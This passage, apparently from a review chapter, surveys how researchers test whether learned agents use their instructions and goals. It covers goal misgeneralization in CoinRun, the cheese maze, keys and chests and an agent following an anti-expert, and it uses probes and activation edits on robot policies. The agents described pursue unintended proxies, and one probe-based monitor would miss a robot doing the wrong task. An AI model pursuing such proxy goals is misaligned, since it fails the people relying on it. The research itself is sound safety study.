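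Lowe and colleagues measure listening with the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). A tester calculates it in four steps:

1. Create a situation and find the probability p(m) that the sender would send each possible message m.
2. Give the receiver each message in turn, with everything else fixed, and record the probability p(a | m) of each action a.
3. Calculate the joint probability p(a, m) = p(a | m) · p(m), and add it up over the messages to get p(a).
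4. Calculate the mutual information between message and action in that situation, and average it over T situations.

The formula is

CIC = (1/T) Σ_situations Σ_m Σ_a p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

For example, suppose two messages are equally likely. If the receiver turns left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, the CIC is 0.53 bits. If it turns left with the same probability after both, the CIC is zero.

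Researchers need to calculate the mutual information between messages and actions separately for each situation. Suppose the sender always announces its next move truthfully, and the receiver always chooses the best reply. If the rewards change at random from game to game, the best reply to a given message also varies. When a researcher pools all the games, message and action look unrelated, even though the receiver relies on every message.

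If the sender always sends the same message in a given situation, p(m) is 1 for that message and CIC is zero, even if other messages would change the receiver's actions. A tester can avoid this by giving all messages equal weight. Like any measure of influence, CIC also can't show adherence.

#### Informative messages that change nothing

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sent a message and then chose an action. Each round, both agents saw a new random table of the rewards for each combination of actions. The agents appeared to communicate, since in games with two actions the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

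The receivers almost entirely ignored these messages. The published CIC values have a floor above zero, and a value at the floor means the message had no influence. With two actions, the floor was 1.386 and the average was 1.408, and 89.3 per cent of games were within 2 per cent of the floor. With eight actions, 99.9 per cent of games were.

A further experiment ruled out usefulness as the reason the messages had become informative. Lowe and colleagues trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages that agents tried to send were still just as informative about their actions. The likely cause was the network's design, in which the same internal layers produced both the action and the message. When a separate network produced the messages, the relationship between messages and actions nearly vanished.

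The receivers ignored information about what the other agent was about to do because the message was redundant, like an instruction for a scene with only one task. Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the other agent's action, and removing the message hardly reduced the probes' accuracy because the reward table already provided about as much information.

#### Substituting messages between language models

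Some language-model agents exchange internal activations instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tests whether the receiving model uses the content of these messages. It replaces the message about the current problem with one that the same sender produced for another problem of the same kind. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a similar test that shuffles the messages among the questions.

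The substitution splits the total effect of communication into two parts:

effect of the real message = effect of another problem's message + gain from the right content

On a set of school mathematics problems, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was only 1.00 percentage point less accurate with messages than without them. It was still clearly sensitive to their content, because a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the right content raised it again by 5.17. On harder problems, the right messages raised accuracy by 15.00 points and messages about other problems raised it by 8.33, so more than half of the apparent benefit of communication didn't depend on receiving the right message.

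### When the swap is itself unfamiliar

Even if a swapped instruction is an ordinary sentence, the policy may never have received it in that scene. The policy may use instructions normally but fail because the combination of instruction and scene is new.

Xie and Alanwar's main comparison is open to this objection. All ten instructions in the Goal suite had appeared with the shared scene in training, whereas the swapped instructions in the Object suite were new to their scenes. The contrast between 97 per cent and zero therefore reflects both how familiar the instructions were and whether they were needed. Testers can't fully avoid this problem, because if a scene always had the same instruction in training, any other instruction will be new to it.

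How a policy fails helps in judging the objection. Confusion should produce hesitation and failed attempts, which could account for some of π0.5's "neither" outcomes. OpenVLA-OFT instead completed the scene's usual task almost every time, just as it did when the instruction was gibberish. The new instruction had no effect on this policy, though its novelty might explain why.

Fang and colleagues ran a useful control in which they removed the trained task's object from the scene. The instructions were still new to these scenes, and removing the object made the scenes themselves less familiar. Yet the arm touched the named object in 64.4 per cent of attempts, up from 39.0 per cent. If unfamiliarity had been the whole problem, removing the object should not have helped.

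Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on five of the new combinations, all tasks from the Spatial suite on which it had never succeeded. Its success rate on the five rose to 28 per cent when the training data contained them and one original task, but was only 4 per cent when the data contained them and all 40 original tasks. This suggests that the novelty of the tasks was not the only obstacle, though neither run shows whether the policy chose the wrong object or failed to carry out the right task.

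Training on only one new task brought success on that task to 90 per cent, but a policy with one task can succeed without using the instruction. A better test would be to train the policy on several requests in some scenes and one request in others, then swap the instructions in the single-request scenes. If the policy followed the new requests there, it would have learned to use language beyond the combinations of scene and request it was trained on.

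Even a clear failure on that test wouldn't show whether the policy had encoded the new request. Jiang and colleagues found that a changed instruction could often be recovered from inside a policy even when it didn't change which target the policy chose.

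## Environments that separate the goal from its proxy

Some agents have no instruction to swap because they are supposed to respond to an object in the world, such as the coin in CoinRun. The tester has to move the object so that the intended goal and its proxy are no longer in the same place. The agent's sensors still work normally, so the image shows the coin in its new position.

After the change, the agent may reach the intended goal, reach the proxy, or get stuck on the way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, distinguishes *capability generalization failure*, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly, from goal misgeneralization, in which it clears every obstacle but arrives at the wrong place.

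### Agents and devices

The formal definition has two conditions. The policy earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of fixed reactions. To make the second condition precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that the policy took:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

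p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A *device* is a rule that maps each observation to an action without reference to any goal. Each goal or device has a weight η, which reflects how plausible it seemed beforehand. The *agent mixture*, p_agt, is the weighted average, over all possible goals, of the probability that a policy pursuing that goal would produce this path. The *device mixture*, p_dev, is the same average over devices. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths.

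Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed themselves to represent each kind of behaviour. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means a more probable path.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
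| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The mixtures identify only the wandering path as having no goal. Reward then distinguishes the path to the goal's old location from the path to its new one.

This was feasible because every goal in the grid had the form "reach this square". In a video game, reward could depend on anything on the screen, so nobody can list the possible goals or say how plausible each one is. The sums also soon become too large to compute. The most realistic way to find p(τ | R) would be to train a new agent on every candidate reward, which is also impractical. For their trained agents, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible proxy and checked whether the agents' behaviour fitted it.

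*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, defines the term for any learning system and without using mixtures. The policy's behaviour in the new setting must be consistent with some unintended goal and inconsistent with the intended one. The policy must also be capable of achieving the intended goal. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would make it perform well. This condition excludes policies that do the wrong thing because they can't do the right one, but it is hard to check without tuning the policy.

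### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on adapted versions of Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate a new level each time. The agents usually saw 100,000 different levels. They learned to handle new layouts from this variety, but the CoinRun agent still ran past coins that weren't at the end of the level.

In the first of two maze games, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained more agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. This made the corner an imperfect proxy, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large.

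In the other maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, a count that excludes cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues describe this as generalizing by colour instead of shape. Whether it is an error depends on what the designers intended, since the training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well.

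In the last game, *keys and chests*, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

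### The invisible coin

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a few collected coins don't show that it was seeking them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if it ignored it. Suppose an agent misses the coin in 60 of 100 levels when the coin is invisible and in 50 when it is visible. Seeing the coin then accounts for ten of the 50 visible coins it collects.

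Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent somewhat, although the paper describes the agent as generally ignoring the coin "completely". The agent may sometimes have wanted the coin, or a coin on a platform might have altered the agent's jumps in a way that led to more collisions with it.

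Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that hiding the coin had almost no effect. Their agent, also trained with the coin at the end, earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The two studies used different training algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues gave their network a memory. Shah and colleagues also measured average reward, which falls when an agent dies before reaching the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues counted deaths separately from missed coins. A small influence could appear in one measure and not in the other. In both studies, the coin had far less influence than the agent's designers would have wanted.

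### How often training must separate the two

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far from the end of the level the coin could appear in training. Spreading it over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for their agent to collect coins anywhere.

Later experiments found that 2 per cent is not enough in general. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a *non-distinguishing* level as one where every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly therefore loses no reward on such a level. In a *distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. Moving the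 coin doesn't always separate the two goals, because an agent on its way to the end may be unable to avoid the coin.

Their theorem shows why rare distinguishing levels may not help. The total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, or 0.02 if 2 per cent of levels are distinguishing. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible score, it can stop at this policy whenever α is no larger than ε. Like the information bound, the theorem shows that training can end this way, but not that it will.

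Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how large the share had to be in three simple maze games, using ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels.

| Rewarded goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to a dish that usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

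Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so their failure to pursue the goal wasn't due to a general lack of skill. Training for substantially longer helped slightly in the game with the dish. The researchers also tested training methods that search for levels where the agent does badly. These belong with the methods for finding neglect before release.

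### What the mouse saw

The 89 per cent preference for the yellow gem depended on details of the image. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time, so in many trials the agent couldn't have chosen the line because it couldn't see it.

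The researchers rebuilt the game with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of the agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the original result wasn't caused only by the lines being invisible. But when they were offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line.

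A preference for colour as people see it doesn't explain this, since people see both green and red as different from yellow. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either. An agent that uses the green grid would mistake a green line for the goal, but not a red one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines also predicted much of its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

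The explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to follow the line's shape when offered a yellow line and a red gem. The agents again split about evenly between the two, and the researchers don't know why.

The experiment also needed a baseline for how often an agent reaches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time. In these small mazes, a policy that pursues only one object will therefore reach it first in about 80 per cent of trials. A tester who expected 100 per cent would wrongly conclude that the policy had only a partial preference for that object.

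Two agents trained the same way from different random seeds can perform equally well but pursue different things when a test separates the goal from its proxy, so testing one doesn't show how a retrained copy will behave. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

The designers of these games separated the goal from the proxy on purpose and trained agents for the experiment. Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built to learn from demonstrations. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team, describes the task. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit several coloured spheres in a cyclic order that it isn't told. It gains a point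 for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one, except that the first sphere it enters always earns a point. Five spheres have 24 possible cyclic orders, and the reverse of the correct order also counts as correct, so a guess is right one time in twelve.

During training, the agent sometimes had an expert partner that knew the order in which to visit the spheres, though the expert could drop out partway through an episode. Following the expert was much easier than guessing the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next and stayed for the whole episode. The agent followed the anti-expert, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than a random policy.

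The agent had the information it needed to notice the mistake. It could tell the spheres apart because its distance sensor reported the colour of each one in view. It also had a memory, and Shah and colleagues report that it received its past reward as an observation. It couldn't observe the correct order directly, and nothing in its observations marked the partner as unreliable, but a penalty straight after copying the partner's move was enough to show that the move was wrong.

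The reward signal was an input that the agent should have used, and the partner's path was a proxy for what the agent would have learned from that signal. Whenever the expert was present in training, its path revealed the order, which made the reward signal redundant. The signal was useful in episodes without a partner, so the agent had a reason to learn from penalties when alone, but no reason to use them to check its partner.

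The test gives weaker evidence about the agent's ability. The agent clearly could navigate and imitate, but working out an order by trial and error is a different skill, and following the anti-expert doesn't show whether the agent had it. A run with no partner, scored by how quickly the agent stopped repeating a penalized move, would help show whether it did. The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn when to copy.

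An agent's own success can also separate a goal from its proxy. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a small grid game earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were almost always worth having. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

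### Predicting what an agent will pursue

A designer would like to know in advance which feature an agent will follow when several fit its training. Brown and Young (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. They trained 108 agents this way, some in a single stage and others with a second stage that had a different goal. They trained another 190 with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298.

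They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen as a goal. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had never taught the agents how to choose between two such objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

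P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

One score per object can fit an agent's choices only if those choices are roughly consistent. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases, excluding near ties.

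Agents kept their early goals after learning new ones. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

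Brown and Young explain both patterns with a simple model in which an object's value depends on its features, and training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a fixed target. In a stripped-down version, an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Both start at zero, the target is 2, and any increase is split equally between them.

| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
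|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, training on the red cross doesn't change the values of blue and diamond. In the third row, the red cross starts with a value of 1 because the agent already values red. Training needs to add only 1 more, and the cross shape gets half of that. Since the agent can reach its goal well enough using the old feature, training gives it little pressure to learn the new one. Similarly, a policy that can infer the task from the scene gets little pressure to learn the instruction.

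The full model lets features differ in strength and affect one another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Its predictions were correct in 87.71 per cent of cases when they included episodes where the agent reached neither object, and in 79.03 per cent when they covered only the choice between the two. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28 and 71.69 per cent of cases, respectively.

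These figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model's error hardly grew when they held out a quarter of the training histories. The order of the stages mattered less than the individual examples suggest, since a version of the model that ignored order was right almost as often (87.10 and 78.58 per cent).

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw. Object size may be part of the reason. Each square here was 16 pixels wide, whereas in the largest of the original mazes the agent saw squares two or three pixels wide, too small to show much shape. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history. They argue that the many similar histories make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some individual preferences would change with a new seed.

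### Ignoring the coin or pursuing something else

Researchers describe the CoinRun agent both as ignoring the coin and as pursuing another goal. The descriptions are compatible but lead to different predictions. Hiding the coin should not affect the agent's behavior if it ignores the coin, while an agent pursuing another goal should keep reaching that goal when the starting point, obstacles and route change.

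The invisible-coin baseline tests the first claim. Testing the second requires changing the proxy, so Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back. The trained agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the end of the level", though ordinary test levels could not have shown the difference.

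The same network's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different proxy from the part that chose actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent had passed through. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the estimate. Because the two parts had learned different proxies, it is doubtful that the agent had a single goal.

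Other agents responded to the intended goal but gave too much weight to something else, so "ignores" is the wrong word for them. The agent in keys and chests opened chests, and the agent with the shields collected apples, though fewer than it should have. We can predict what these agents will do with spare keys or without monsters if we say they have an unintended goal, but not if we say they neglected an input.

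Brown and Young's results support saying that the agents had goals in a limited sense, because a few scores predicted their choices in situations they had never encountered. But an agent can choose consistently without representing a goal internally. A network whose visual layers simply responded more strongly to crosses than to rings would also choose consistently. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the behaviour fit a goal, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent represents one.

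A more telling experiment would remove the proxy and keep the intended goal, as Fang and colleagues did when they took away the object that a robot arm kept reaching for. In CoinRun, a tester could start the agent against a solid wall at the right-hand end, with the coin a short distance to its left. If the agent turned back for the coin, that would be good evidence that it gave the coin some value, even if it preferred going right. If it kept pushing against the wall, it might be ignoring the coin, or it might never have learned to travel left because it was trained to run right. To tell these apart, the tester would first need to show that the agent could move left. Evidence from inside the network can help where behaviour is ambiguous, and researchers have looked for it in a maze agent trained to find cheese.

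## Looking inside the network

To explain why the maze agent sometimes ignored the cheese, researchers changed activations inside its network and watched where it went. Most attempts to look inside an agent are less direct. Some only highlight the parts of the input that seem important, and others extract information from the network without testing whether the agent uses it.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over the agent's input. It is brighter where changing the image would alter the network's output more. The *Jacobian* method calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The *perturbation* method blurs one small region at a time, and the *object* method paints over one object at a time with the background colour.

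In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also used this to explain its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three.

Atrey and colleagues then tested such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. A bright patch over the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew brighter when they moved them right.

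Their test in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, bears more directly on which inputs an agent relies on. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early. The map had therefore highlighted an input that mattered, one that few designers would have expected the agent to need. But the score stayed about equally bright whichever change they made, and its brightness was at best weakly correlated with the loss of reward (0.04 to 0.27).

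Over 1,000 frames, enemies' brightness had no substantial relationship to their distance from the player. This ruled out a third explanation, which was based on the impression that enemies became brighter as they approached.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. The maps also have the same weakness as blanking an input, because a blurred patch or a missing object may be unfamiliar to the network. If the goal marker is bright on a map, blurring or removing it changes the network's output, but the agent may not be pursuing the goal.

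### What a probe can read

Probes test whether a network's activity contains specific information. Jiang and colleagues trained probes on two of the robot policies that kept picking up the wrong grocery item, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using activity averaged over the words of the instruction. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on robot tasks. Each of the ten simulated scenes appeared with six different targets, so the probes couldn't have done this by recognizing the scene.

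This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers read the activity at the positions where the object's name enters the network, so a high score in the early layers is almost inevitable. The high scores in later layers show that the name was still present there, but not that it had reached the part of the network that generates movement.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also probed the part of the model that produces actions. In π0.5, a probe identified the goal with 76.4 per cent accuracy from the vision-language part and 62.6 per cent from the action part, so some information about the goal reaches the action part, though less clearly. They also report probe accuracy above 99 per cent for every language-using model they tested, but those probes only had to recognize the category of prompt, such as empty or ordinary, which is much easier than working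 out which object a prompt names.

A probe can also be insensitive to the instruction. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate how much of a task π0.5 still had to do, measured as the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the last. The probe was very accurate on ordinary demonstrations (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and left the images as they were. The probe's estimates hardly changed, so they indicated steady progress on a task that the robot wasn't doing.

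Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish *weak decodability*, in which a probe works on ordinary data, from *strong decodability*, in which it also stays accurate when a relevant input changes. They trained another probe at a deeper layer, adding examples with swapped nouns, labelled as showing no progress. This probe responded to the swap, but its R² on ordinary demonstrations fell to 0.33. The label was only an approximation, since nobody had measured progress on the swapped tasks.

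The policy had the same problem as the first probe. When the researchers ran the policy with a swapped noun, the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. They propose using the first probe to raise an alarm when progress stalls, but such a monitor would probably miss a robot that smoothly carries out the wrong task.

The researchers also tested *steerability*, whether changing the signal changes the action. They altered the activity at one layer so that the probe would read 20 per cent more progress. The increase did not appear in later layers, and the robot did not switch to actions from a later stage of the task. Although the probe was accurate, it had not identified a signal that the researchers could use to control the robot. They tried only one edit, of one size and at one layer, so progress might influence actions in some other way.

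### From the instruction to the movement

Jiang and colleagues went beyond probes to test how far the instruction's influence extends. In simulation, their policies mostly returned to the old object after the target changed. They also completed the old task in 69.5 to 95.0 per cent of attempts, so the new instruction had not simply disrupted their behaviour. Two of the policies also returned to the old object on a real robot arm, π0.5 in 80.8 per cent of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2 per cent.

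Yet the words had some effect, particularly in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. An unrelated sentence cut success there from at least 97 per cent to between 4 and 12 per cent. Random nouns left success higher, at 49.0 to 81.5 per cent, probably in part because the list of nouns to replace didn't include "stove", so an instruction such as "turn on the stove" stayed intact.

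To see where the words take effect, the researchers used a *layerwise action readout*. At each layer l, and at each step s in refining a movement from noise, they applied the model's own output stage to the unfinished internal state. This gives a rough version of the movement that the network is preparing. They then compared the result under a changed instruction q with the result under the original:

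D(q, s, l) = (1/d) ‖ â(q, s, l) − â(original, s, l) ‖²

Here â is the movement read out and d is the number of actions, so D is an average squared difference. In all four models, D was generally largest for an unrelated sentence, smaller for another object in the scene and smallest for an object that wasn't there. The differences usually grew in later refinement steps.

D measures how much a sentence influences the movement, but not whether the movement shifts toward the requested object. The unrelated sentences had the most influence, although they usually named nothing in the scene. The output stage also wasn't trained on unfinished states, so the readout doesn't reliably predict what the arm would do.

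Jiang and colleagues next measured *attention*, the operation by which each token collects information from other tokens. They estimated how much of the information reaching the action tokens came directly from the words of the instruction. For π0.5, the share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

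They conclude that the instruction contributes weakly, but these shares are a poor guide to its influence. On RoboTwin, where the share was 1.7 per cent, an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success from 72.8 to 48.9 per cent. On LIBERO, the share hardly varied between suites, although the instruction is essential in the Goal suite and redundant in the Object suite.

The last part of the study compared the models before and after fine-tuning. In the original π0.5, the internal states for instructions that named the same object were similar. After fine-tuning, the states in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. To measure the shift, the researchers broke the activity of both versions into 12 shared components. They then calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the target could:

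U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

Each R² is the share of the variation that those factors explain together. From the second layer onward, all 12 components came to depend more on the scene and less on the target. GR00T N1.7 also shifted towards the scene.

The shift fits the idea that fine-tuning on scenes with one usual task teaches a model to infer the task from the scene. But a robot needs information about the scene to move accurately, so a policy that follows its instructions might show the same shift. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Fine-tuning the same model on scenes with several tasks each would show whether its activity changes in the same way.

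### Changing what the maze agent has encoded

*Activation resampling* is a substitution test inside the network. Researchers run the agent in one situation but replace part of its internal activity with activity recorded in another. If that part encodes the goal's position, the agent should act as if the goal were where it was in the recorded situation.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used this method on one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with cheese in a five by five square region around the upper right corner. They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they call a *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so it ignored the cheese only some of the time.

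The cheese's position partly explained whether the agent reached it. Mini and colleagues tried to predict this using the cheese's distance to the corner, its straight-line distance to the decision square and the number of steps between the cheese and that square. Their predictions were correct 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. The agent therefore seems to respond to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if walls make the route long.

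About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 values, called *channels*. Each channel works like a small map of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from mazes where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. As a control, they used activity from different mazes with the cheese in the same place, which changed the action in 11 per cent of cases.

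The gap is good evidence that the cheese's encoded position affects the agent's choice. The 11 per cent means the channels also carry something else. The 40 per cent probably understates how much the cheese's position matters, because moving the cheese doesn't always change which way the agent should turn. The agent also treated the substituted position much as it treated real cheese, going to a position near the corner and ignoring one far away.

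When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 values, in channel 55, to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching place in the maze. They couldn't send it everywhere, and places far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target.

They scored this control by the agent's average probability (a geometric mean) of taking each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of processing the cheese's position that they hadn't found.

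These experiments help determine whether the agent ignores the cheese or pursues something else. The network encodes the cheese's position, which can change the agent's route, but the effect depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues had to count how often the agent goes to the corner instead from its behaviour, because finding the channels alone would not have revealed this.

### Blocking the routes between words and actions

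*Attention blocking* prevents one group of tokens from collecting information from another. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied it at two stages of π0.5. In the first, the model processes the images and the instruction together, so information can pass between them. In the second, the action tokens draw on both. The table shows π0.5's success on the four LIBERO suites, with 200 episodes per figure.

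| What the researchers blocked | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Words to actions | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| Exchange between words and images | 11.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Both of these | 10.5% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Images to actions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal suite is the most informative because success there depends on the instruction. π0.5 still succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time when its action tokens had no direct access to the words. The instruction must have reached them through the image tokens, which had already received information from the words. When Shi and colleagues blocked that transfer, success fell to 11.5 per cent, about chance level, even though the action tokens still had direct access to the words.

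This affects how to interpret Jiang and colleagues' attention shares. If the instruction reaches the action tokens through the images, a measure of direct contributions will count its influence as visual. The words could therefore have a small share and still strongly influence the movement.

By contrast, OpenVLA, an older robot policy, failed every time when the researchers blocked the action tokens' access to the text. When they blocked access to the images instead, it still succeeded in 16 to 44 per cent of episodes on the three shorter suites. OpenVLA processes its input in order, with the image before the instruction, so the text tokens can take in information from the image tokens but not the reverse. Blocking the text therefore removes both the instruction and much of the information the model has drawn from the image.

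That is one reason not to conclude that OpenVLA follows its instructions better. Another is the score of zero on the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task. If blocking the text had removed only the instruction, a policy that had learned to use the scene could still have succeeded, so the zero suggests a more general breakdown.

On the Long suite, blocking the exchange between words and images reduced π0.5's success to zero, but also blocking the words from the action tokens raised it to 71.5 per cent. The words must therefore have interfered with the robot's movements when the model had not combined them with the images in the usual way. Shi and colleagues warn against treating these failures as equivalent to failures in ordinary use. Their tests identify the routes the model needs under one kind of interference, and they leave it to later work to test whether restoring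 a route would repair the model's behaviour.

### Replacing the activity

Grant and colleagues ran a test of that second kind. They gave π0.5 an empty instruction, and it succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts on the Goal suite and 22 per cent on the Object suite. They then copied in the vision-language part's activity from a run with the correct instruction, and success rose to 80 per cent on Goal and 70 per cent on Object. In four of the five VLAs they studied, changing this activity only at the instruction's positions restored the choice of goal, but random changes and changes taken from the wrong task did not.

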